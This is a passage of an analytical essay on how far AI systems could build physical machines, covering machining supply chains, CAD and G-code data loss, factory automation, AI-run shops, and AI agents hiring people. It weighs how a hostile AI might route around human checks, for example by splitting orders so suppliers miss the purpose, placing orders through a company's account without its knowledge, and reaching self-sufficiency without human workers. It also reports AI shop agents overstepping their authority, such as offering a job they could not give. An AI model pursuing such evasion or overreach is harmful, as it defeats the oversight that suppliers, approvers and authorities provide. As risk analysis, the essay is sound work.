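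In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly diagnosed congestion at the port but ordered nothing because 104 units were already in transit. Those units were stuck behind the congestion, and the importer had no stock for four weeks. DeepSeek over-ordered during a two-week canal closure. Demand was about 20 units a week and 117 were already on the way, but it ordered another 80 and paid for air freight. Deb and Krishnan also cite *AIM-Bench* (2025), which found that models, like people, tend to turn small changes in demand into large swings in orders.

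### Keeping the machine running

The milling machine also needs spare parts. Its spindle, the shaft that turns the cutter, runs in precision bearings that can wear out or be damaged in a collision. Electronic drives power the motors. A failure in any of these parts, or in the control, can stop the machine.

A service engineer often has to do the repair. After fitting a new spindle, the engineer checks that it is square to the table, because a tilted spindle would spoil the bores. After working on the axes, the engineer may measure their movement with a laser and enter corrections in the control. Otherwise, an axis could travel farther than commanded and put the bores too far apart.

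A few companies, including FANUC, Siemens and Mitsubishi Electric, make the controls for machines from many builders, so a shop that buys from several builders may still depend on a single control maker. Switching to another brand of control after a failure is difficult because it often means replacing the drives and motors too.

Controls and drives also depend on the electronics industry. As of the August survey (ISM, 2026), electronic components had been in short supply for 18 months in a row, electrical components for 14 and memory for 8. In the July survey, one maker of electrical equipment said lead times and price swings were arguably worse than during the pandemic. The surveys don't measure how many machine repairs these shortages delayed.

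A factory can protect itself by keeping spares. Suppose it has 20 identical machines and each spindle fails once every five years on average, or four failures a year in total. If a replacement takes 50 days to arrive, the survey's average for maintenance supplies, then with two spares no machine will be waiting for a spindle about 98% of the time. If a replacement takes a year, the factory needs eight spares for the same protection. Spares give the factory time to find another supplier, but it still has to replace each one it uses.

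Automation makes a factory use up its supplies faster. If existing machines ran three times as many hours, they would use roughly three times the metal and cutters each year, and their spindles would wear out in about a third of the time. The factory would need fewer people on site but more metal, cutters and spare parts from its suppliers.

### The tungsten shortage

Most metal-cutting tools in machine shops are made of tungsten carbide, a very hard material that stays sharp at high temperatures. China mines about 79% of the world's tungsten and processes about 86%, according to Indian Defense News' *China’s Tungsten Export Ban Drive Global Supply Race* (2026). China began requiring export licences in February 2025, but it did not ban exports altogether, as that title suggests. *Houston, We Have A Tungsten Problem* (Prinsights, 2026) reports that China authorised only 15 companies to export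 tungsten in 2026 and 2027.

The effect built up slowly. By October 2025, the price had not quite doubled, according to Reuters' *Rising tungsten prices worsen oil drillers’ inflation worries* (2025). It then rose much faster. Canadian Mining Journal's *Western tungsten prices nearly quadruple China’s* (2026) gives these average prices for ammonium paratungstate, the intermediate product from which processors make tungsten:

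| Month | Rotterdam, per kg | China, per kg |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | $34.60 | $28.92 |
| September 2026 | $290.06 | $86.02 |
| October 2026 | $278.22 | $74.43 |

China's tungsten exports fell much less than these prices might suggest. The Standard's *Tungsten market split drives new Western price tools* (2026) reports that they were 25% lower in the first eight months of 2026 than a year earlier. Finished tools also rose less in price than the raw material. Wood Industry's *Tungsten Supply Tightness Raises Tooling Cost Risks* cites increases of 20 to 38% over seven months for some tungsten-heavy drill bits, while the metal's price rose about fivefold.

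Even so, the shortage affected machine shops. In April 2026, the head of the French public investment bank Bpifrance said that manufacturers had been using their old cutting tools for nine months, and that suppliers were telling them to buy Chinese ones. PRWeb's *Supply Chain Realities Cut Deep for US Machine Shops Producing Manufactured Parts* (2026), a press release, describes suppliers that hold their prices for a week instead of a quarter, and shops that stockpile cutting inserts or run them longer, at the risk of spoiling parts.

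Shops can make each cutter last much longer by cutting more slowly, but jobs then take more time. The five aluminium plates would hardly be affected, since the shop could use high-speed steel cutters if it had no carbide. A tungsten shortage therefore reduces output and raises costs well before it stops production. The same would be true if a government tried to slow down a hostile AI's factories by blocking their supply of cutters, and the effect would be weaker still if the AI had stockpiled them.

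Replacing the Chinese supply takes years. Indian Defense News reports that production at one Spanish mine, El Moto, is expected to start in early 2029. Recycling could help sooner, but Canadian Mining Journal's account suggests that Western countries lack the capacity to process the scrap they already have.

Machine tools are similarly vulnerable because many of their motors use rare-earth magnets. China also dominates production of these magnets, and in April 2025 it began requiring export licences for several rare earths and magnets containing them. ISM listed rare-earth components as in short supply in July 2026 but not in August.

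A factory that made its own carbide cutters would need tungsten carbide powder, cobalt to bind the grains, a furnace that reaches about 1,400 °C and diamond wheels to grind the edges. It would then depend on the suppliers of these things instead of a cutter supplier, and the furnace and grinding machines would need spare parts too.

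## Joining the steps into one automated factory

A shop could buy software that programs the cut, a robot that loads the blocks and a CMM that measures the plates, and still need people to complete an order. Somebody has to move information between systems, notice when a step has gone wrong and do the work that no system covers. The steps that remain slow also limit how much the faster ones can reduce the total time for the order.

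### What gets lost between programs

The plate's designer, programmer and inspector often use different software and may work for different companies. They usually exchange the model as a STEP file, a neutral format that most CAD programs can read. According to *CADWorld* (2026), conversion to STEP generally drops the feature history, the sketch constraints and the relations between parts in an assembly. The programmer then receives the plate as a set of finished faces, and can measure the 250 mm between the bores but can't change it by editing one number.

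The version of STEP determines whether the file also carries the tolerances. An AP203 file holds only the shape, so it describes the bores as two 25 mm cylinders without their H7 tolerance. AP242, first published in 2014, can include the machine-readable tolerances that automatic inspection programming relies on. Fischer, Rosche and Trainer (2016), in *Investigating the Impact of Standards-Based Interoperability for Design to Manufacturing and Quality*, cite a 2012 survey in which small suppliers spent two to four hours adding such information to a simple machining model, and twice as long for the inspection model. Few of them received it from the customer in the model. This may not have changed much, since Gau (2025), in *The Gap Between OEMs’ 3D MBD and Supply Chains*, writes that translation and manual data entry are still the rule, although his column also promotes software that does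 this work.

Other formats cover the later steps:

| Format | What it carries | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| STEP AP203 | Exact shape | Tolerances and editing history |
| STEP AP242 | Shape and tolerances | Editing history and most thread data |
| G-code | Movements, speeds and tool numbers | The part's features and tolerances |
| STEP-NC (AP238) | Toolpaths linked to the features they cut | The axis movements of a particular machine |
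| MTConnect | Positions and status from a running machine | Commands to the machine |
| QIF | Tolerances, measuring plans and results | How to cut the part |

Even AP242 can lose information the plate needs. Bijnens (2024), in *Model Based product Definition for improved transfer of tolerance information*, examined exports from four widely used CAD systems and found that the STEP versions in use don't include threads. One system exports a tapped hole as a plain hole, while another adds a loose surface around it that other programs can't interpret. An M8 thread, 8 mm across, might arrive as a 6.65 mm hole or a 6.8 mm one, depending on whether the software uses the thread's inner diameter or the drill size. The file usually omits the thread's depth as well. A designer can add a note, but notes can be lost too. In a test by Fischer and colleagues, every dimension, tolerance and datum reached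 the inspection software, but none of the general notes did.

One-sided tolerances, such as that of an H7 bore, cause a different problem. In Bijnens's example, an opening may be between 100.0 and 100.2 mm wide. The CAD model shows 100.0, but the machinist should aim for 100.1. If the programmer shifts the toolpath to allow for this, the simulation compares the cut with the 100.0 mm model and reports damage that isn't there. An automated system therefore has to distinguish these false alarms from real damage.

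The step from CAM to the machine loses still more information. G-code dates from the 1960s, and *Formalizing Linear Motion G-code for Invariant Checking and Differential Testing* (He and Nandi, 2025) describes it as the de facto standard for mills, laser cutters and 3D printers, but one that lacks good tools for analysis. In the program for the plate, the line X275 sends the boring bar to the second bore. The line doesn't indicate to the control that this hole must be precise, or that its distance from the first one matters.

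G-code also has dialects. Autodesk's *What's Next for G-Code?* explains that machines with different capabilities need different codes. CAM software therefore uses a separate translator, called a post-processor, for each type of machine. If the shop moves the plates to another mill, somebody has to generate a new program and check it. If the machinist corrects the G-code at the machine, the CAM file stays wrong, and the mistake may recur in the next order.

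Engineers developed STEP-NC to solve these problems. STEP Tools' *The STEP-NC AP238 Standard* describes a ten-year international effort to replace G-code with a language that connects each operation to the design data behind it. According to the trade magazine Cutting Tool Engineering, a five-axis STEP-NC program describes how the cutter moves, and the machine's control calculates the axis movements. The magazine warned that the standard would not be widely adopted until users asked for it, because machine and software vendors follow customer demand. But users had little reason to ask for a format that their machines couldn't read, and G-code is still the standard.

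MTConnect carries information in the other direction, from the machine to other software, which can expose errors in the plan. In one test at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a simulation predicted that a feature would take 15 seconds to cut, but the machine took 80. NIST's *Benefits in MBE* (2017) traces the difference to small chamfers, or bevelled edges. The machine finished each one before it reached the programmed speed. A scheduling system that relied on the simulation would have underestimated the cutting time for that feature by a factor of five.

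No single format covers the whole job, and a NIST presentation hosted by the standards body OMG advises companies to choose the best standard for each area. Many companies are trying to link the data across these areas into what the industry calls a digital thread. EY (2026) reports that 72% of the aerospace and defence companies it surveyed have implemented one, but also that disconnected pilot projects often don't lead to anything larger.

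No format carries the unwritten knowledge that Karvonen describes. Theo Saville runs CloudNC, which sells software that automates CNC programming. In *The hidden bottleneck holding back American manufacturing isn’t machines — it’s knowledge* (2026), he argues that unwritten knowledge also includes how to quote for a job. He says hundreds of US factories use CloudNC's software, but that it took ten years to build and may never be complete.

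AI could probably remove much of the data problem fairly soon. Language models are getting good at work like comparing a drawing with a CAD model and filling in a missing thread. An AI system that designed and made its own parts could also avoid most of the translation. Bijnens describes a mould-making company that aims to automate 75% of its CNC programming by colouring surfaces according to their tolerances. He thinks this works because the company always makes the same kind of product and its designers and machinists work under one roof. An AI running the whole process would also bring design and machining together, whatever part it was making.

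### Testing models against drawings

*Testing the Digital Thread in Support of Model-Based Manufacturing and Inspection* (Hedberg, Lubell and colleagues, 2016) describes a NIST test with three machined parts, in which one supplier worked from drawings and another from models with machine-readable tolerances. Annotating, machining and inspecting a part took an average of 60.3 hours with drawings and 18.5 hours with models, or 69% less. SOLIDWORKS's *Proven MBD Value Metrics* (2016), a software vendor's summary of the test, gives savings of between 65% and 80% for the individual parts. It also reports that a misread drawing led to a hole going all the way through one part, which had to be scrapped.

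Delivery times differed even more. The supplier with the models delivered in about five weeks, while the one with the drawings took about eight months. Better data probably explains only part of this gap. The supplier with the drawings stopped work 12 times to ask questions about them, for an average of 2.8 days each time and 34 days in total. NIST puts the difference in active working time at 5.8 days. Together, these leave more than five months of the gap, most of which was presumably waiting. SOLIDWORKS notes that the supplier took the job out of its queue whenever it had a question, which may have delayed the job more than waiting for the answers did. One supplier may also have been busier than the other.

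Fischer and colleagues found a less impressive result when they also counted the designer's time. These are their hours for a heat sink, added up from the separate tasks:

| Work | Model with tolerances | Drawing only | Shape model plus drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing and annotating | 16.2 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| Planning and programming the machining | 8.2 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| Programming and doing the inspection | 2.2 | 7.9 | 8.4 |
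| Total | 26.6 | 19.4 | 17.4 |

Putting the tolerances in the model saved almost six hours of inspection work but no machining work, and it took the designer almost 13 hours longer than making a drawing. The designer spent about nine hours learning the software and fixing faults in the data, so a practised designer would be much faster. Even then, the customer would do the extra work and the supplier would get most of the benefit, which may be one reason drawings have lasted so long. Software that added the annotations automatically would reduce the customer's extra work.

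### Ten steps that each work 98% of the time

An order for the plates goes through about ten steps: modelling, quoting, planning, programming, buying the metal, setting up, cutting, deburring, inspecting and packing. Suppose each step succeeds 98% of the time, the failures are independent and nobody catches them. The chance that the whole order succeeds is then

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82,

so nearly one order in five goes wrong. For 98% of orders to succeed, each step would have to work 99.8% of the time.

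Catching errors is often easier than avoiding them. If a check after each step caught nine errors out of ten, and the system then repeated the step, about 98% of orders would succeed without any improvement in the steps themselves. But roughly one order in six, or about five a week in a shop with 30 weekly orders, would stop at least once for a correction. An AI system could correct a bad program by itself, but a plate jammed in a vice might need a person.

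The timing of the check also matters. Correcting the bore spacing in the CAD model takes seconds. The same error wastes a plate if it is found after cutting, and could hold up the customer's whole machine if it is found after delivery.

As with first-article inspection, the checks also have to be independent. If the export to STEP loses a thread, an inspection program generated from the same file won't check for it. In an ordinary shop, a machinist would probably wonder why a bolt hole has no thread.

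### How much faster software can make an order

Suppose software work takes up a share *p* of the time for an order, and AI makes that work *s* times faster. If everything else stays the same, the whole order becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law. If *p* is 0.3, making the software work ten times faster speeds up the order by a factor of 1.37. Making the software instantaneous raises that factor only to 1/0.7, or about 1.43.

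The experiment by Uski and colleagues on one-off aluminium parts provides real values for the formula. For the more complicated part, made from a CAD model and a drawing, the work took about five hours and 20 minutes:

| Task | Minutes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Programming the machining and the inspection | 88 | 27% |
| Fitting the tools into holders and measuring them | 150 | 47% |
| Sawing the block and clamping it for cutting and measuring | 40 | 12% |
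| Checking the program on the machine | 5 | 2% |
| Cutting | 14 | 4% |
| Finishing, including removing sharp edges by hand | 20 | 6% |
| Measuring | 4 | 1% |

Programming takes 27% of the total time, so even instantaneous programming would make the job only about 1.4 times as fast. Cutting takes just 4%, so a much faster milling machine would hardly help.

Preparing the tools took the most time, but it is also one of the easiest steps to shorten. Many shops keep their common cutters measured and loaded in the machine. If all the tools had been ready, the job would have taken 171 minutes, with programming taking about half of that, so instantaneous programming would have doubled the speed. Automating physical work therefore makes faster software more useful, and doing both can speed up a job much more than doing either alone. With the tools ready and programming ten times faster, the job would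 take about 92 minutes, less than a third of the original time.

These are minutes of work, and customers usually wait much longer than the work takes. In NIST's test, the 34 days of stoppages were about 14% of the eight months the supplier with the drawings needed. If an AI system had answered every question immediately and nothing else had changed, the parts would have arrived only about 1.2 times as fast. The gain would have been larger if prompt answers had also kept the job in the queue.

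The formula's main weakness as a forecast is that it assumes the rest of the process stays the same. An AI system could change the process, for example by designing the plate around cutters already in the machine or by choosing a supplier with metal in stock. It could also write the program while the metal was on its way, in which case writing the program faster wouldn't bring the delivery forward.

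### Attempts to automate whole factories

General Motors made one of the most expensive attempts. Under Roger Smith, its chairman from 1981 to 1990, the company spent tens of billions of dollars on new plants and equipment. Its showpiece plant in Detroit-Hamtramck opened in 1985 with about 260 robots for jobs such as welding and painting on a few related luxury cars. Several thousand people still worked there. Press accounts described robots spraying paint on each other instead of the cars.

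General Motors also had trouble getting its robots and controllers to exchange data, because they came from many suppliers. It promoted a common standard, the Manufacturing Automation Protocol, but the standard never caught on widely. A California plant that General Motors ran jointly with Toyota became one of its most productive, with much less new technology. Toyota's methods relied on workers to stop the line and fix the cause of a fault, which the new robots couldn't do.

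DARPA, the US military's research agency, concentrated on information instead. Its Adaptive Vehicle Make programme, which began around 2010, aimed to develop military vehicles about five times faster. Its planned foundry, iFAB, was mostly software that would turn a digital design into process plans, machine programs and instructions for workers across a network of existing workshops. People in those workshops would still handle setup and assembly. In 2013, a team of three won a million-dollar prize for designing the drivetrain of an amphibious vehicle. DARPA never held the planned contest for the complete vehicle, so the programme didn't show that the approach could produce one.

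Tesla tried to automate much of the final assembly of a single car model, the Model 3, in a factory with roughly 10,000 workers. A complicated network of conveyors delivered the parts. The conveyors didn't work well enough, and in 2018 Tesla removed them, gave some jobs back to people and added an assembly line in a large tent. Elon Musk, the chief executive, called the excessive automation his own mistake. The company reached its target of 5,000 cars in a week at the end of June, about six months late. Car body welding remained highly automated.

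One of Tesla's robots struggled to pick up fluffy fibreglass mats and place them on battery packs. Engineers eventually tested whether the mats were necessary, found they weren't, and dropped them. A capable AI system might have asked much earlier whether the mats were needed, so this example is weaker evidence about future automation than about automation in 2018.

Several Chinese companies now advertise "dark factories", which supposedly need no lighting because nobody works on the production line. Xiaomi claims its smartphone factory in Changping, Beijing, can run around the clock and make about ten million phones a year. Even if this is accurate, the factory makes a small range of similar phones in large numbers, so engineers can spend months perfecting each machine's movements. People still maintain the equipment, and there doesn't seem to be an independent count of how many.

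The American company Hadrian makes precision parts for many defence and aerospace customers, so it is attempting something closer to the five plates. Hadrian (2026) announced in August that it had raised $1.37 billion. It has four sites totalling almost three million square feet and plans to add production lines for munitions and autonomous systems. Dina (2026), in *A defence startup that builds AI factories just raised $1.37bn*, reports that Hadrian's software, Opus, handles scheduling, tool routing and inspection. Hadrian claims that Opus cuts lead times from months to days. If so, most of the time saved must come from less waiting, because programming and cutting rarely take months.

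Hadrian still needs a lot of people. It is hiring and training operators, engineers and technologists, and Dina reports that it plans to nearly triple its workforce to 2,000 within a year. That implies it has about 700 employees now, or one for every 4,300 square feet, though two of the sites are new and may not be fully in use. Output could be growing faster than the workforce, so the hiring doesn't show that the automation has failed. Better evidence would be the number of parts Hadrian makes per worker and the share of new parts that go from order to delivery without anyone stepping in, but Hadrian gives neither figure in its announcement.

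## Ordering parts and directing human workers

A company that orders parts from Hadrian doesn't need to know whether a person or a robot loaded the machine, and neither would an AI system. The main objection to judging an AI's ability to affect the physical world by how far factories have automated is that an AI could pay or persuade people to make things long before it could do without them.

### Buying the plates online

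Companies such as Xometry and Protolabs sell machined parts through a website. To order the plates, the engineer would upload the CAD model and choose the alloy, quantity, finish and delivery date. Software measures the shape, warns about thin walls or deep pockets, and usually shows a price within about a minute. An AI agent that can use a web browser could place the order the same way.

The instant price depends mostly on the part's shape. Unless the customer asks for more accuracy, these services typically machine metal to within about 0.13 mm, five times the error the drawing allows on the bore spacing. To get H7 bores, the engineer has to attach the drawing, and an employee often reads it before confirming the price.

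People also do much of the work that follows. Xometry passes most orders to independent machine shops, where machinists plan the job, set up the machine and measure the parts in the usual way. Protolabs has its own factories and software that generates toolpaths for shapes within its design rules, but its staff still load machines, finish parts and inspect them. Protolabs advertises delivery in as little as a day for simple parts. More often, an order takes between a few days and three weeks, and anodising or a formal inspection report adds time.

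An AI that buys parts this way avoids most of the difficulties of automating a shop. The machinists who do the work already have the unwritten knowledge that Karvonen describes. The AI still has to get the design right, because the machinists probably won't notice if the shafts are the wrong size for the customer's machine.

Someone also has to unpack the parts, assemble the machine, connect the power and diagnose any faults. An AI would need to direct people for weeks to get that done.

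### Shops with an AI manager

The best public evidence about AI systems managing people comes from retail. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* experiment (2025), a version of Claude ran small shops in the company's offices. After the first phase, Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the model for the job, although the model was good at finding suppliers of unusual products.

For the second phase, Anthropic and its partner, Andon Labs, switched to newer models, gave the shopkeeper better records of its costs and made it check prices and delivery times before answering customers. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Adding a second AI agent as chief executive helped much less. The chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same model and had many of the same weaknesses, so the chief executive was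 a poor check on the shopkeeper.

People delivered the goods, stocked the shelves and approved every purchase. They also stopped some bad decisions. The two agents were ready to sign a contract to buy onions months ahead at a fixed price, which a 1958 US law forbids. The shopkeeper agent tried to hire a staff member as a security guard for $10 an hour, although it had no authority to employ anyone and the offer was below California's minimum wage.

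Andon Labs then gave an agent called Luna a shop in San Francisco, $100,000 and instructions to make a profit. The company's agents can recruit people with little help. Luna hired the shop's workers, though Andon Labs is their legal employer. When a café run by another agent needed a barista, that agent advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers, according to Fortune (2026).

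Keeping a business running has been harder. When the store opened, Luna expected to make a profit within three months, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. After four months, the store had lost $62,000, Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports. Rent for that period comes to $30,000, and Andon Labs chose the premises, so Luna's decisions may explain only part of the loss. But Luna approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop with no staff and forced it to close. Kaia Rivera, who works there, told the New York Times, "I have to boss the boss more than in a normal situation."

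Luna needed human help with its first dismissal. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna had forgotten its own attendance rules. IBTimes UK's *AI Boss Fires Employee for Being Late 17 Out of 23 Shifts* adds that Andon Labs prompted Luna to review the rules. Luna first suggested a warning and recommended dismissal only after another prompt. People then reviewed the decision and carried it out.

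The company's café in Stockholm had similar trouble. In the café's early months, its AI manager spent about $38,000 and took in $9,000, according to the Israeli news site Ynet. The manager ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, and staff had to correct such mistakes on site.

These few shops belong to one company that wants to find out what goes wrong, so they are weak evidence about AI managers in general. Still, recruiting people already seems easier for an AI than managing them reliably. Andon Labs blames poor memory for many of Luna's mistakes. On a project to build a machine, a forgotten change to a drawing could waste weeks. Ordinary project-management software could prevent many such mistakes, and newer models may need it less. An AI with plenty of money also wouldn't have to make a profit.

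### Hiring strangers for errands

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents post paid tasks for people through a software interface. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* reports early offers of $100 to hold up a sign in public and a request to collect a package from a post office. It describes the site as probably just a gimmick. RentAHuman now claims more than 787,000 profiles and holds payments in escrow, with a third party keeping the money until the work is done.

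It is hard to tell how many requests come from AI systems. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined 303 listings from February and found that 32.7% arrived through software channels instead of the website. People can use those channels too, so this doesn't prove that an AI was acting alone. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, studied 779 task listings from the end of May, nearly all of them on RentAHuman. The platforms labelled only 72 as coming from agents or bots, and those 72 came from 20 display names. The labels may miss many others, because in Mehta and Deshkumar's sample the site labelled every listing from the software channels as human.

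The market also looks small. Almost half of the 779 listings YeckehZaare studied involved some physical action, but requesters had already cancelled 404 of the 779, and two rival sites were nearly empty. If the company's figure is right, there are about a thousand profiles for every listing in that study. Plenty of people have signed up, but few AI systems seem to have useful errands and the money to pay for them.

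Older software directs far more people than these new sites do. Ride-hailing apps choose drivers' next passengers, and many warehouse systems send workers to particular shelves. These jobs suit remote direction because the workers already have the skills and the software only has to supply the next instruction. Directing someone to assemble an unfamiliar machine is harder, because the AI would also have to explain each step and recognise mistakes.

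### Can a model make a beginner competent?

One large randomised trial has tested whether language models help beginners with difficult hands-on work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, about half could use the leading language models as well as the internet, while the others had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with the models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

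Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27% and 12%. So few people finished, though, that the researchers would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a benefit even if the models had doubled the odds of success. They later pooled all the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with the models also tended to get further before they failed.

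Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Watching someone do the work may have taught them more than reading instructions. But the models tested are now out of date, and there doesn't seem to be a comparable trial with newer ones. The participants also had to decide what to ask the models. An AI that watched through a camera and interrupted when it saw a mistake might help much more.

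Beginners in a machine shop, like those in a biology laboratory, have to learn things that are hard to put into words. Because the two settings differ in other ways, the result is only weak evidence that an AI could not quickly train office workers as machinists. It is less relevant to an AI that can afford to hire experienced machinists.

### Could better direction raise output tenfold?

Forethought expects AI-directed human labour to come before fully automated factories, because it requires better thinking but not better robots. Workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones, so that AI systems could advise each person in real time and use the recordings to improve the whole factory. In a summary of the same research, Forethought suggests this could increase physical output tenfold within a few years.

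The estimate multiplies three gains:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run organisations | 3 | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm |
| More manual workers | 2 | Office workers change jobs once AI does their work |

The factors multiply to 12, which Forethought rounds down to about 10. Forethought calls the individual factors uncertain, and each looks too high for a machine shop.

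The factor of 2 for workers would be hard to reach even on Forethought's own figures. In the studies it uses, a worker three standard deviations above the mean produces 1.6 to 1.9 times the average, and only about one worker in 740 is that good. AI would have to bring everybody up to that level or slightly beyond it. Some of the difference probably comes from dexterity and years of practice, which advice can't quickly give to others. The machine also limits how much a better worker can produce. In the earlier example, the batch of plates took 90 minutes of setup and 100 of cutting. A machinist who set up twice as fast would finish in 145 minutes instead of 190, so the machine would produce only about 1.3 times as much.

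The factor of 3 for organisations has some support in machining. If the other shops in the 2025 Top Shops survey ran their machines for as many hours as the leading shops, they would get about 1.8 times as many hours from them. A larger gain is possible, since even a running machine isn't always cutting. But firms differ in their equipment, products and workers, and better management can't quickly change all of these. Since some top firms are productive because they employ better workers, multiplying this factor by the first factor counts part of the gain twice.

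Rich countries could in principle double their number of manual workers by moving office workers into manual jobs. But many would be beginners, and the trial by Hong and colleagues gives little reason to expect them to become skilled quickly. They would also need machines. A second shift could use the machines that stand idle at night, but the estimate for better-run organisations already includes some of those hours.

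With factors of 1.3, 1.8 and 1.5, output would rise about 3.5 times. These factors are also guesses, but they show how sensitive the result is to the inputs. Materials could limit the increase further, because aluminium smelters already run day and night. Forethought's estimate also assumes AI systems that manage better than the best human managers, and Luna is far from that. Forethought expects regulation and people's willingness to adapt to slow the process.

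Even a threefold rise in a few years would be extraordinary, and it would help pay for the automated factories that Forethought expects to follow. But an AI trying to build one dangerous machine wouldn't need any growth.

### What the people involved can see

When an AI depends on people, they have chances to stop it. They can notice something odd, ask what it is for, refuse the job, work slowly or call the police. In the Andon Labs and Anthropic experiments, people caught many mistakes this way. But they knew an AI was in charge, could see much of what it was doing and worked for companies that wanted them to correct it.

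A machinist who makes five aluminium plates for a stranger has none of these advantages. The drawing gives the bore diameters but not the purpose of the machine. The shop may ask questions about the drawing, but it can settle them all without learning what the part is for. Companies routinely buy the parts of one machine from many suppliers, none of whom sees the whole machine. Mehta and Deshkumar make a similar point about RentAHuman, where workers see only the task and cannot reliably tell whether a person or a program is hiring them.

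Some checks apply even when a machinist suspects nothing. Parts suppliers generally know who is paying and where the parts are going, and in many countries they must not deal with people or companies under sanctions. Governments also keep export control lists of sensitive goods, including many military parts and some very precise machine tools, and sellers need a licence to send these to certain countries or users. The controls often cover drawings and technical advice too. They can also apply to unlisted goods if the seller knows or suspects that the buyer intends a forbidden use.

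These controls make it harder to buy equipment that is dangerous in itself. They do much less to restrict ordinary parts, such as a plate with two bores, which aren't on any list. The checks are also meant to establish who the customer is, so an order from a legitimate company's account would normally pass even if an AI system had placed it without the company's knowledge.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that marketplaces where agents hire people need filters that check combinations of harmless-looking tasks. That seems right, but a marketplace can only check combinations of the tasks it receives. The paper also recommends experiments that plant an error and measure whether the person supervising an AI notices it, and how fatigue or supervising several agents at once affects this. Such experiments would show better than the shop trials how much protection human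 involvement provides.

People who work on the assembled machine can recognise a danger more easily than parts suppliers can. An electrician who installs it sees how large it is and how much power it needs, and the assembly crew may see it run. A refusal from one of them matters more than one from a machinist, but a single refusal may delay the AI by only a few days unless the person also reports what they saw. They need somewhere to report it and somebody who can act on the report before another crew finishes the job.

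The person who approves the AI's spending may be best placed to spot a harmful purchase. In Project Vend, the AI shopkeeper had no access to a payment system, so a human had to approve each purchase and could compare it with all the others. A company can adopt the same rule cheaply, but it works only if the AI has no other source of money and the approver keeps reading the requests after the first few hundred turn out to be harmless.

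## How fast a fully automated industry could grow

An AI system that depends on machinists, electricians and the people who approve its spending has to keep them willing to help. To do without them, it would need an industry that can run, repair and copy itself, which is much more than an unattended machine shop.

Hogge's shop already makes parts overnight with nobody present, but people load the bars, set the tools and test the program beforehand. A factory without people would have to do that work too, recover from its own faults and keep going from one order to the next. It could still buy its spindles, cutters and electricity from companies that employ people. An industry without people would also have to produce those things, the machines that make them and the chips that run the AI.

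If everybody disappeared, only the self-copying industry would keep running indefinitely, so whether AI systems could survive without human workers depends on it.

### What self-sufficiency requires

This is why Cotra defines her milestone, the self-sufficient AI population, by the whole chain of production. The AI systems would have to maintain the power plants, mine the quartz for new chips, and find substitutes when a fuel or mineral ran short. They would have to be doing this work already or be able to take it over quickly. If everyone died while people still maintained the power plants, the AI might not be able to build enough robots before the electricity failed. Cotra thinks AI might reach the milestone within five years. She also expects a confusing period when people still do a few jobs and nobody knows whether the AI could replace them.

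In 1980, engineers working on a NASA study met a version of this problem when they designed a factory that would copy itself on the Moon. They expected Earth to keep supplying parts that were light but hard to make, such as microchips and ball bearings. An AI could stockpile such parts, but growth would use them up quickly. Suppose an industry can make everything except one kind of bearing and has enough of them to last eight years at its present size. If the industry doubles every year, it uses one year's worth in the first year, two in the second and four in the third, and runs out early in the fourth.

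Repairs are another obstacle. In Cotra and Lee's debate, Lee argues that a robot that needed a new elbow motor every week wouldn't be worth using, however well it worked in between. He gives the example of Starship, whose simple delivery robots already seemed to work well on pavements six years ago. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee suspects that maintenance costs and low profit margins are part of the reason.

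### Two quick estimates

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examined whether AI could make the economy grow about ten times as fast, and considered nine counterarguments, including production bottlenecks. Researchers have since estimated how fast physical production could expand if machines did all the work.

Forethought starts by treating American manufacturing as one big factory that makes more factories. In 2022, US manufacturing used $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment and added $2.6 trillion of value. (Forethought's note gives these figures in billions, which must be a slip, since all US fixed assets come to about $50 trillion.) At that rate, manufacturing would take about two years (5.4/2.6) to produce as much value as its buildings and equipment are worth. The new factories would also produce, so with continuous reinvestment the doubling time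 would be about 1.4 years.

Forethought doesn't make that correction, but it makes several others. Factories often take more than a year to build, and about half the cost of production is human labour, which robots would replace at some lower cost. On the other hand, automated factories could run day and night, and better management by AI might make them two to four times as productive. Forethought concludes that the number of robots could initially double in about a year, although it gives "a few years" in one line at the end of its appendix. The basic ratio is also crude, because US manufacturers make a lot of food and medicine, which can't be used to build factories, and because the ratio leaves out the mines and power plants that supply those manufacturers.

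Forethought also estimates how long a robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and twice as productively would do $240,000 of work a year, so it could earn back its $100,000 price in five months. Binder assumes a cheaper robot, at $30,000, and values its work at $30 an hour. Working around the clock, it would do $720 of work a day and pay for itself in six weeks.

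Neither result is a doubling time, because the price of a robot includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it, which is spread over all the robots the factory will make. Doubling the number of robots within months would mean building new factories just as quickly, which would cost much more. Forethought therefore raises its estimate to between one and two years, then lowers it to about one year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of the robot's price.

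The payback times also depend on robots being as fast as people. The Leju robots in the bearing factory take more than twice as long as workers do. If Binder's robot worked at half a person's speed for half the day, it would take about 24 weeks to pay for itself. That would still be a very good investment, so demand for capable robots would probably be very high even if they were fairly slow.

### Binder's model of the whole economy

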